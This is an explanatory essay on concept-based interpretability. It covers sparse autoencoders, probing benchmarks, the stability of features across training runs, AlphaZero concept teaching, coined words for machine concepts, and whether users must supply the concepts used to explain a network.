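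A language model that names discovered concepts can write any phrase, so it is less limited than a word list, but it can still only offer descriptions that people have words for. It may also lack the expertise to recognise a pattern. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) looked for features in an open-source relative of AlphaZero and interpreted one as a threat from a rook by studying the positions that activated it most. He argues that automated analysis cannot fully replace people, especially where the task needs expert knowledge, because the naming model is itself a black box.

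### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have a mixed record. They have produced some striking demonstrations, such as a chatbot that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer after Anthropic researchers increased the activation of one feature. But after simpler methods did better on two large benchmarks, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority.

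Peng, Movva and colleagues reconcile these results by arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. A known concept is named in the task, as in "Does this text mention dogs?" or "Make the model less sycophantic," while an unknown concept is the answer being sought, as in "Which concepts predict how many people click on a headline?"

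A concept is "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it before the search as the answer to the question. The concept itself may be familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know in advance that surprise predicts clicks. Grass is an unknown concept for a user who has never suspected that the zebra classifier relies on it. An unknown concept need not be new to humanity, as some of the concepts from AlphaZero may have been, and the network may or may not have had a label for it.

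### Two benchmarks with known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on a model's raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. An ordinary probe used the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text. An SAE probe used up to 128 features, the ones whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

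Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has five ordinary kinds of probe. To avoid crediting SAE probes for chance results, they chose the probe that did best on validation data for each task, then measured it on separate test data. They chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than when they chose from the ordinary probes alone.

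The researchers had expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, and training data with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

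An earlier study at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used these highest values on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. After the researchers gave those probes a good way to use the whole text too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

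Peng, Movva and colleagues explain that an SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain more information about a concept than the activations do, and in practice contain less. The tests with few examples were still worth doing, because a few well-organised features could have helped a probe with little training data.

The second benchmark, *AxBench* by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests both steering and detection in four layers of two Gemma models. For each layer, the researchers sampled 500 concepts from the automatically generated names of SAE features, which should if anything favour the SAEs. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and ordinary answers from the Gemma models were the negatives. The detection test also included harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. Each concept had 144 training examples and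 about 72 test examples.

For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The results include:

| Method | Detection (area under the curve) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
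| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows use the same SAEs and differ only in how the researchers picked the feature. Picking the feature named after the concept gives a detection score of 0.695, while picking the one that best fits the training examples gives 0.917. Much of the SAEs' poor result therefore comes from the feature names. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic names tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. But a user with labelled examples could instead take the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which is simpler and works slightly better.

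The detection test was probably too easy to distinguish between the better methods. Counting words scores 0.914 without using the network's activations, so the generated texts must have differed a lot in vocabulary. Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks are better evidence because most of them used existing data made for other purposes.

In the steering test, asking the model to include the concept worked far better than any of the activation changes in the table. Features that detected the concept better did not steer better. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs. This agrees with Pahde and colleagues' argument that a classifier's weights are often the wrong direction for representing a concept.

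The steering result is also less settled than the detection result. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench's ratings and one of the same Gemma models. Peng, Movva and colleagues mention increasingly positive results for SAEs with known concepts and do not claim that SAEs must fail with them.

### Concepts that nobody specified

For the other half of their argument, Peng, Movva and colleagues rely mainly on two projects from 2025. In the first, Movva and colleagues looked for concepts in texts that predict an outcome, such as how much attention a headline gets or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. They trained an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. They selected the features that best predicted the outcome and had a language model name them. Each name became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines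 about protests get more attention.

One study compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with other ways to discover concepts, such as topic models, prompting a language model, or selecting from the embeddings without an SAE. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. This comparison directly supports discovering concepts from the model because all the methods had the same task.

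In the second project, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a language model produces its answers, using a method closely related to the SAE. The model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active after the model finished the first line and before it started the second. This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this with interventions. When the model added 36 and 59, one feature represented a final digit of 5 and another represented a sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50. Combining the information from both features gives 95. This method of addition would have been hard to guess and test for.

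The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits these four studies well, but Peng, Movva and colleagues drew it after seeing the results. A case from Kantamneni and colleagues suggests that the distinction may be too neat. A single SAE feature distinguished human texts from ChatGPT texts with an area under the curve of 0.82, but it seemed to respond mainly to punctuation. The researchers then found in the data that the ChatGPT texts ended more often in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. Nobody had asked about the last character, so this was a true discovery, but an ordinary probe could have led to it too. When they ran one on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation.

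One advantage of the SAE was that its features already had names and examples the researchers could read. It also splits the activations into many separate features, whereas a probe gives only one direction per task.

Peng, Movva and colleagues add that errors matter less in discovery because researchers can check the result without the SAE. If a feature's name suggests that surprise attracts clicks, researchers can label headlines for surprise and see whether the surprising ones get more clicks. A badly named feature would fail this check. The method works for questions about headlines and readers, but to find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to intervene on the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

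For the zebra classifier, an SAE might produce a feature whose strongest examples all show grass. The user could then test grass like any other user-defined concept. The two benchmarks suggest that, once grass is a known concept, the ordinary probe will detect it at least as well as the SAE feature that led to it.

### Different seeds, different features

A discovered list of concepts would be more convincing if a second search produced the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which determines their initial weights.

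The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to match features between the two SAEs. They paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, which is an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

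Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and SAEs with about 131,000 features. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

The unshared features had lower-scoring names on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its name scored 0.865, but its similarity to its matched feature in the other SAE was only 0.10. A user therefore can't conclude that the zebra classifier doesn't represent grass just because one SAE has no feature for it. An SAE trained with another seed might have one.

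How many features recur across training runs depends on the SAE. SAEs with the $\lambda$ penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies that used the penalty had found more than 90% of features shared in smaller SAEs for GPT-2. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased as more features were added. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

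An SAE's features can be an arbitrary concept set, in the sense used earlier. Nobody has to choose the concepts, but they depend partly on the random seed used to train the SAE.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that SAEs differ but argue that there may still be one correct set of features behind them. They call these features atoms. Their starting point is that a network's representation of any input $x$ is a sum

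$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is how strongly the input shows it. There may be a huge number of atoms, $M$, but at most $K$ of them are active for any one input.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which this description is unique. The sum must be exact for every input, the directions must be distinct enough that the representation determines which atoms are active, and every possible set of $K$ atoms must occur together in some inputs, in sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of features can describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. A smaller dictionary can describe every input exactly only by sometimes using at least $2K$ active features, and one that does so with the same $M$ and $K$ must consist of the same atoms.

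Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain the idea using the example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, the person needs a second word that means "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient if the two sometimes appear apart.

The theorem assumes that atoms exist and shows what follows. The researchers admit that one could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt that assumption. The richness condition is also demanding, because with thousands of atoms, most sets of $K$ would be very odd combinations, such as Byzantine art, tax relief and meningitis in one text.

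Their second theorem is closer to practice because it covers SAEs that are too small to hold all the atoms and that rebuild the activations only approximately. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, an SAE with $m$ features recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the share for the $j$-th most common atom and $C$ is a constant. In other words, the SAE finds an atom if it is common enough compared with all the atoms that don't fit. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. This assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active features and that its loss is close to the lowest possible.

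The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, and that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested both predictions on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts.

In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Llama-based one had a match in all five larger SAEs, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. Chance cannot explain this in a space with thousands of dimensions. But two features can have similar directions and still respond to different inputs. When the researchers instead matched features by how closely their values correlated, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

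The following example shows why the second comparison matters. It gives the share of words with each beginning that activated the feature for words starting with "a" in the Gemini model:

| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 features, the feature's direction was still mostly that of "a", but separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on many of the words instead. Researchers call this feature splitting and often see it as a sign that SAE features are unstable. According to the theory, the general feature should return once the SAE has room for both the general and the specific ones, as it did here. Allowing more active features in the smaller SAEs also removed the splitting.

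To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions were shared, depending on the pair of collections. As a baseline they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions were shared, and for most pairs almost none were. This suggests that the overlap between SAEs is not only due to similar texts. PCA is an easy baseline to beat, though, because when the data vary almost equally along two directions, a small change in the data can change both completely.

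These figures are closer to Paulo and Belrose's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. The overlap is 26 to 59% between collections and 30 or 42% between seeds. Both papers find a stable core and a large remainder. Paulo and Belrose take the remainder as evidence that no universal set exists, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg say it consists of rare atoms and of mixtures that a larger SAE would separate. For example, one feature in a small SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest SAE had a separate feature for each.

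The experimental results support the theory's general predictions, but the theorem does not precisely predict them. Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as common as the first. If $C$ were 1, the theorem would guarantee only about 64 recovered atoms in an SAE with 4,096 features. The researchers found nearly 3,000 persistent directions. They note that their guarantee is weak and that simulated SAEs also recovered far more atoms than the guaranteed number.

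A comparison between the two embedding models gives more mixed evidence for the researchers' suggestion that different networks may share the same atoms. Only about 11,000 of the 131,072 features (roughly 8%) in one model's largest SAE had a match in the other's with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 21% had a match at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers have not yet tested the theory on an image classifier or on the internal layers of a language model, where Paulo and Belrose found the instability.

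The second theorem also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. If every zebra in the SAE's training pictures stands on grass and no other picture shows grass, an SAE of any size may learn a single feature for both. Co-occurrence confounds a CAV in the same way.

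## The argument that the concept set must come from the user

Discovery methods do not remove the need to choose, since their results depend on the size of the autoencoder, the training data and sometimes the random seed. If somebody's choices will shape the explanation anyway, the person who wants the explanation seems a good candidate to make them. One can turn this thought into an argument for a stronger claim:

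1. An explanation answers someone's question, so it must use terms that this person understands.
2. The labels a network was trained on do not contain the terms people ask about, such as gender or a clinical sign.
3. Neither the network nor its data determines one correct set of concepts.

Therefore the user must supply the set.

The argument rules out the labels and the network as sources of concepts and concludes that the concepts must come from the user. But annotated image collections and language models can also supply lists of concepts, and the premises don't cover them. So even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, though they may support a weaker one.

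### Explanations as answers to questions

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. In his account, a why-question consists of the fact to be explained, the set of alternatives the asker has in mind (the contrast class), and a standard of relevance, which determines what kind of thing counts as an answer.

The contrast class matters even for a very simple classifier. Suppose that stripes and a horse-like body add these amounts to three class scores:

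| Property | Zebra | Horse | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Horse-like body | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If someone asks why the network answered "zebra" rather than "horse", the explanation is the stripes, because the body adds 2 to both scores. If someone asks why it answered "zebra" rather than "tiger", the explanation is the body. TCAV measures the effect on the zebra score alone, which rises with both properties, so it gives the same result for both questions. (A user could separate them by taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores.)

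Kim and colleagues give a mathematical form to the idea that the answer must use terms the person understands. They treat the network's state as a point in a space $E_m$, whose axes correspond to things like pixels and activations. People think in a different space, $E_h$, whose axes are human concepts. An interpretation is then a function

$$g: E_m \to E_h$$

They accept that $g$ may fail for some inputs and can never cover every human concept. They criticize saliency maps partly because users can't control which concepts the maps pick up. They wanted a method that adapts to any concept the user brings, which they call customization, and that requires little or no machine learning expertise. This helped the doctor who reviewed the retinopathy results, because the test used signs she already knew.

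However, "terms that this person understands" could mean terms the person already knows or terms the person can learn from the answer. A patient who asks why the software referred her to a specialist may never have heard of a microaneurysm, but she can learn what it is in a few seconds. If learnable terms are good enough, the vocabulary doesn't have to come from the user. This is easy to accept for microaneurysms, which can be defined in familiar words, but less obvious for a concept that nobody has ever defined.

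### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides a test because AlphaZero plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

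AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared its preferred continuation with a poorer one and looked for a direction $v$, with few nonzero entries, that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are one layer's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the poorer continuation, and $T$ is the number of moves compared. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. This procedure doesn't need anyone to label a position. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

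They then checked which concepts were teachable, using AlphaZero as the teacher and an earlier version of it as the pupil. The pupil had to choose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

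The researchers then filtered for novelty, keeping a concept if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than directions from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% passed both filters.

Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

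| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant. A cruder test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

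The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may come from a general readiness to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that top players already look for such moves routinely. The scores may also understate what the players learned. According to the project's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose a different one.

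In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

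The grandmasters never saw a name for any concept. Schut and colleagues remark that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly novel concept may need a new word. The study is modest evidence that experts can learn to act on a concept they did not supply. It doesn't show that they could use the concept in an explanation, since a player may find the right move without being able to say what it has in common with the other right moves. World champions were also the people most likely to succeed, and a beginner would probably learn little from the same continuations.

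### Words for machine concepts

If ordinary language has no word for a concept, people can coin one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, is a leading advocate of user-defined concepts, but this proposal and her work on the AlphaZero study show that she does not think users must supply all the vocabulary.

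The proposal has three attractions. A word can be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse, it can be combined with other words, and it may reduce confirmation bias. For example, researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A user who did the same with a vector for stripes might notice sooner that the vector responds to grass.

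They also consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can describe any new concept at greater length. They concede that this may be possible but consider it cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time, and they could not form "houseboat". This is a good argument for coining words, but it doesn't show that the user must supply the concept, because the answer can introduce it with either a new word or a long description.

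Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving every other weight unchanged. For a word meaning "single-sentence", the training examples were questions that asked for that kind of answer, each with a very short reply. They used 700 questions with three replies each. To measure success, they calculated

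$$\frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{train}} - x_{\text{base}}}$$

where $x$ is the result with the new word, $x_{\text{base}}$ the model's normal result and $x_{\text{train}}$ the average in the training examples. Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, and the training replies averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, which means answers of about two sentences. For seven concepts, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers, the average was 92%.

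The researchers then asked the model what each new word meant, although it had never seen a definition. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured the effect again, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the model's first one-word synonym closed only 25%.

These results partly support the objection that familiar words are enough, since most of the descriptions worked well. But people had originally defined all seven concepts in familiar words. A harder case was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The coined word gave the researchers some control over this property, whereas examples in the prompt generally did not. They measured only how Gemma responded to the word, so nobody knows whether a person could learn to use it.

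Some descriptions worked for reasons a person would not expect. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one result was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences. The same request reduced the median length for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. People know the word but would not guess that it makes these models brief. Similarly, one description of the word for wrong answers mentions truncated sentences and missing words but not mistakes.

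An explanation can therefore use only familiar words and still mislead the reader. This weakens the case for restricting explanations to the user's own terms, because the main benefit of those terms was supposed to be that the user understands them.

### Terms that the labels lack

The premise about labels is true of most image classifiers. For example, an explanation that used only GoogLeNet's labels could not show that the network associates aprons with women, and one that used only the retinopathy grades could not include any clinical signs.

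Language models are a more awkward case because they learn to predict text, so their possible outputs include "gender", "microaneurysm" and almost any other word a user might ask about. The difficulty with these models is that a word's meaning in the model may differ from the user's, as with "lack".

Even when the labels lack a term, the user need not supply it. McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero for existing chess concepts, but they also applied a method that breaks the activations down into recurring patterns without using predefined concepts. Several of these patterns made sense to people, although AlphaZero had no human labels and no user had asked for the patterns. The premise therefore rules out only explanations limited to the labels, which few researchers would defend.

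### What the data cannot determine

The claim that neither the network nor its data determines one correct concept set would support the conclusion more strongly, because it would also be an argument against discovery. Earlier examples, such as the artificial task with seven complete concept sets, are evidence for this claim. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

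Disentanglement methods assume that a few underlying factors generate each picture, such as the amount of striping and the amount of grass. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its entries. The goal is to learn such a representation from the pictures alone.

Suppose that striping, $z_1$, and grass, $z_2$, are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Now define two other factors:

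$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$ are also independent and standard normal. One can describe the same collection of pictures as generated from $z_1$ and $z_2$ or from $\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$. In the second description, adding stripes changes both $\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$. A method that uses only the pictures cannot determine which description is true, however many pictures it has.

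The theorem extends this to any two or more factors that are independent, so that their joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such factors, there are infinitely many functions $f$ that leave the distribution unchanged but mix the factors completely:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

The factors don't have to be normal. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, one can convert each to a normal variable, mix them as above and convert the results back. The values (0.9, 0.5) then become (0.82, 0.82). Lowering only the first factor to 0.5 changes both results to 0.5. Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors, but they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

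They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could not pick out the good models without the true factors as labels.

The theorem places no restriction on how the factors produce the pictures, and stronger assumptions can make the answer unique. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that are not normally distributed, the classical method of independent component analysis can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. For example, two uniform factors plotted against each other form a square of evenly spread points. Turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, so the mixture looks different from the original. Two standard normal factors form a round cloud that looks the same at every angle. The theorem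 about atomic features by Peng and colleagues relies instead on sparsity and sufficiently varied inputs.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads a method to the right factors, even though the theorem does not guarantee it. The possible remedies it lists are explicit supervision, implicit supervision, and inductive biases (assumptions built into the method or true of the data). A user's labelled examples are explicit supervision, which is only one of these remedies.

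The theorem is also about the factors behind the data, whereas a user wants to know about a trained network. Researchers can see how the network's output depends on its activations, which gives them more information than the pictures do. But this may not be enough either. Suppose the zebra score is $3a_1 + 2a_2$, where $a_1$ represents colouring and $a_2$ stripes. If $u = (a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w = (a_1 - a_2)/\sqrt{2}$, then

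$$3a_1 + 2a_2 \approx 3.54\,u + 0.71\,w$$

Both formulas give the same score for every input and predict the same result for every intervention. But the first gives colouring one and a half times the weight of stripes, while the second gives one nameless property five times the weight of another. If the network is nonlinear, there can be some reason to prefer one description. For example, if the score rises with stripes only up to a certain level, a formula with a separate term for stripes will be simpler.

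Most people would prefer the first formula because they have words for colouring and stripes. That reason is sensible, and it comes from the person, not the network. But a rule that favours sparse features or independent factors could also select a description without the user's input. The premise is therefore largely right, but it shows only that choosing concepts requires some further assumption, which need not be a list from the user.

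### Concepts that nobody suspects

A list from the user also leaves out whatever the user doesn't suspect, which is a serious disadvantage. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for probes in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Probing requires somebody to define a concept precisely enough to label examples of it, so it can find only concepts people were already looking for.

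They mention an image classifier that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A user who tested that classifier for fins and scales might get reasonable scores and never learn about the fingers. In another case, a small network learned to use Fourier transforms to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Researchers understood this strategy only after analysing the network's internal workings, so it could hardly have been on anyone's list of concepts to test.

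Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the problem by planting misleading clues in training data. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. In one version of the hand X-rays, every picture of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers then added the clue to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as relying on the clue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class associated with that clue. For the normal networks used for comparison, the figure was below 10% for every clue.

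When the researchers included the clue among the concepts to test, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. They then looked only at the ordinary concepts, as a user who didn't know about the clue would. The TCAV scores of networks that relied on a clue did not differ significantly from those of normal networks. The scores may still have differed, but a user with a single network would have even less evidence, because they would have no normal network to compare it with.

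Other methods may do better. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown clues. But it also compares explanations for networks with and without the clue, so a user with only one network would still face the same difficulty.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told some participants about the possible clues. The table gives the median rating for each group, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

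| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the participants who had TCAV and knew about the clues rejected the faulty network, but the difference between the groups was smaller than this suggests. Among participants with TCAV, the faulty network's median rating was one point below the normal network's whether or not they knew about the clues, and the warning lowered the ratings of both networks. TCAV may have helped the uninformed participants a little. But their median rating of 3 for the faulty network was in the middle of the scale, which is too high for a network that depends on a planted clue.

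These experiments do not refute any of the premises. An engineer at a hospital can ask, "Does the network rely on anything besides the bones?" The question is clear and uses familiar words, and "hospital tag" would be a familiar answer. But the engineer can't list the tag before learning that it matters, which makes it an unknown concept for Peng and colleagues, however ordinary it is. If the user must supply every concept in advance, nobody can answer the engineer's question.

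### Vocabulary, question and judgement

The conclusion may mean that the user has to supply the vocabulary, the question, or the judgement of whether an answer is adequate. The premises do not support these three readings equally.

Read literally, the conclusion requires the user to supply the vocabulary, and the premises support this reading least. People can learn new terms from an answer, concepts missing from the labels can come from other sources, and the lack of a unique concept set calls for an extra assumption, but not necessarily one supplied by the user. The premises do support a user's right to contribute vocabulary. If a user wants to know about gender or microaneurysms, a method should be able to test for them even though the labels don't include them. The user also has to say what the term covers, since two people may mean different things by "irregular streaks". Kim and colleagues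 call this freedom to add concepts customization, and it is compatible with getting other concepts from elsewhere.

The case that the user must supply the question is much stronger. It follows almost directly from the idea that explanations answer questions, because the same network needs a different explanation depending on whether the user asks why it didn't answer "horse" or why it didn't answer "tiger". The premise about labels also supports this case, since labels reflect what the people who assembled the training data wanted to know, which may not be what a doctor or patient wants to know years later. If several sets of concepts describe the network equally well, the question can also determine which set is useful.

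However, one network may have many users. A doctor may ask about clinical signs, an engineer about hospital tags and a patient about her own scan, so no single person's questions are enough. Users may also miss an important question, as the participants who were not warned about the clues might have done. An open question, such as what else the network relies on, would be a sensible addition to the user's own questions. Answering it requires a discovery method or another way to find concepts that nobody listed.

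Judging an answer involves deciding whether it is useful and whether it is true of the network. The user is in the best position to judge usefulness. The premise about questions and understanding supports this, because only the person who asked can tell whether they understand the answer and whether it addresses what they wanted to know. The lack of a unique concept set also supports it, because when two formulas predict the zebra score equally well, a user can reasonably choose the one about colouring and stripes.

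None of the premises makes the user the judge of whether the answer is true. A dermatologist may find an explanation based on irregular streaks clear, relevant and convincing even if the vector represents something else. Conversely, most people would reject "lack" as a description of short answers, although it predicts what Gemma does. Checking whether an explanation is true requires testing the network, for example by removing the concept or replacing a word with its description, and the result does not depend on whether the user finds the explanation plausible.
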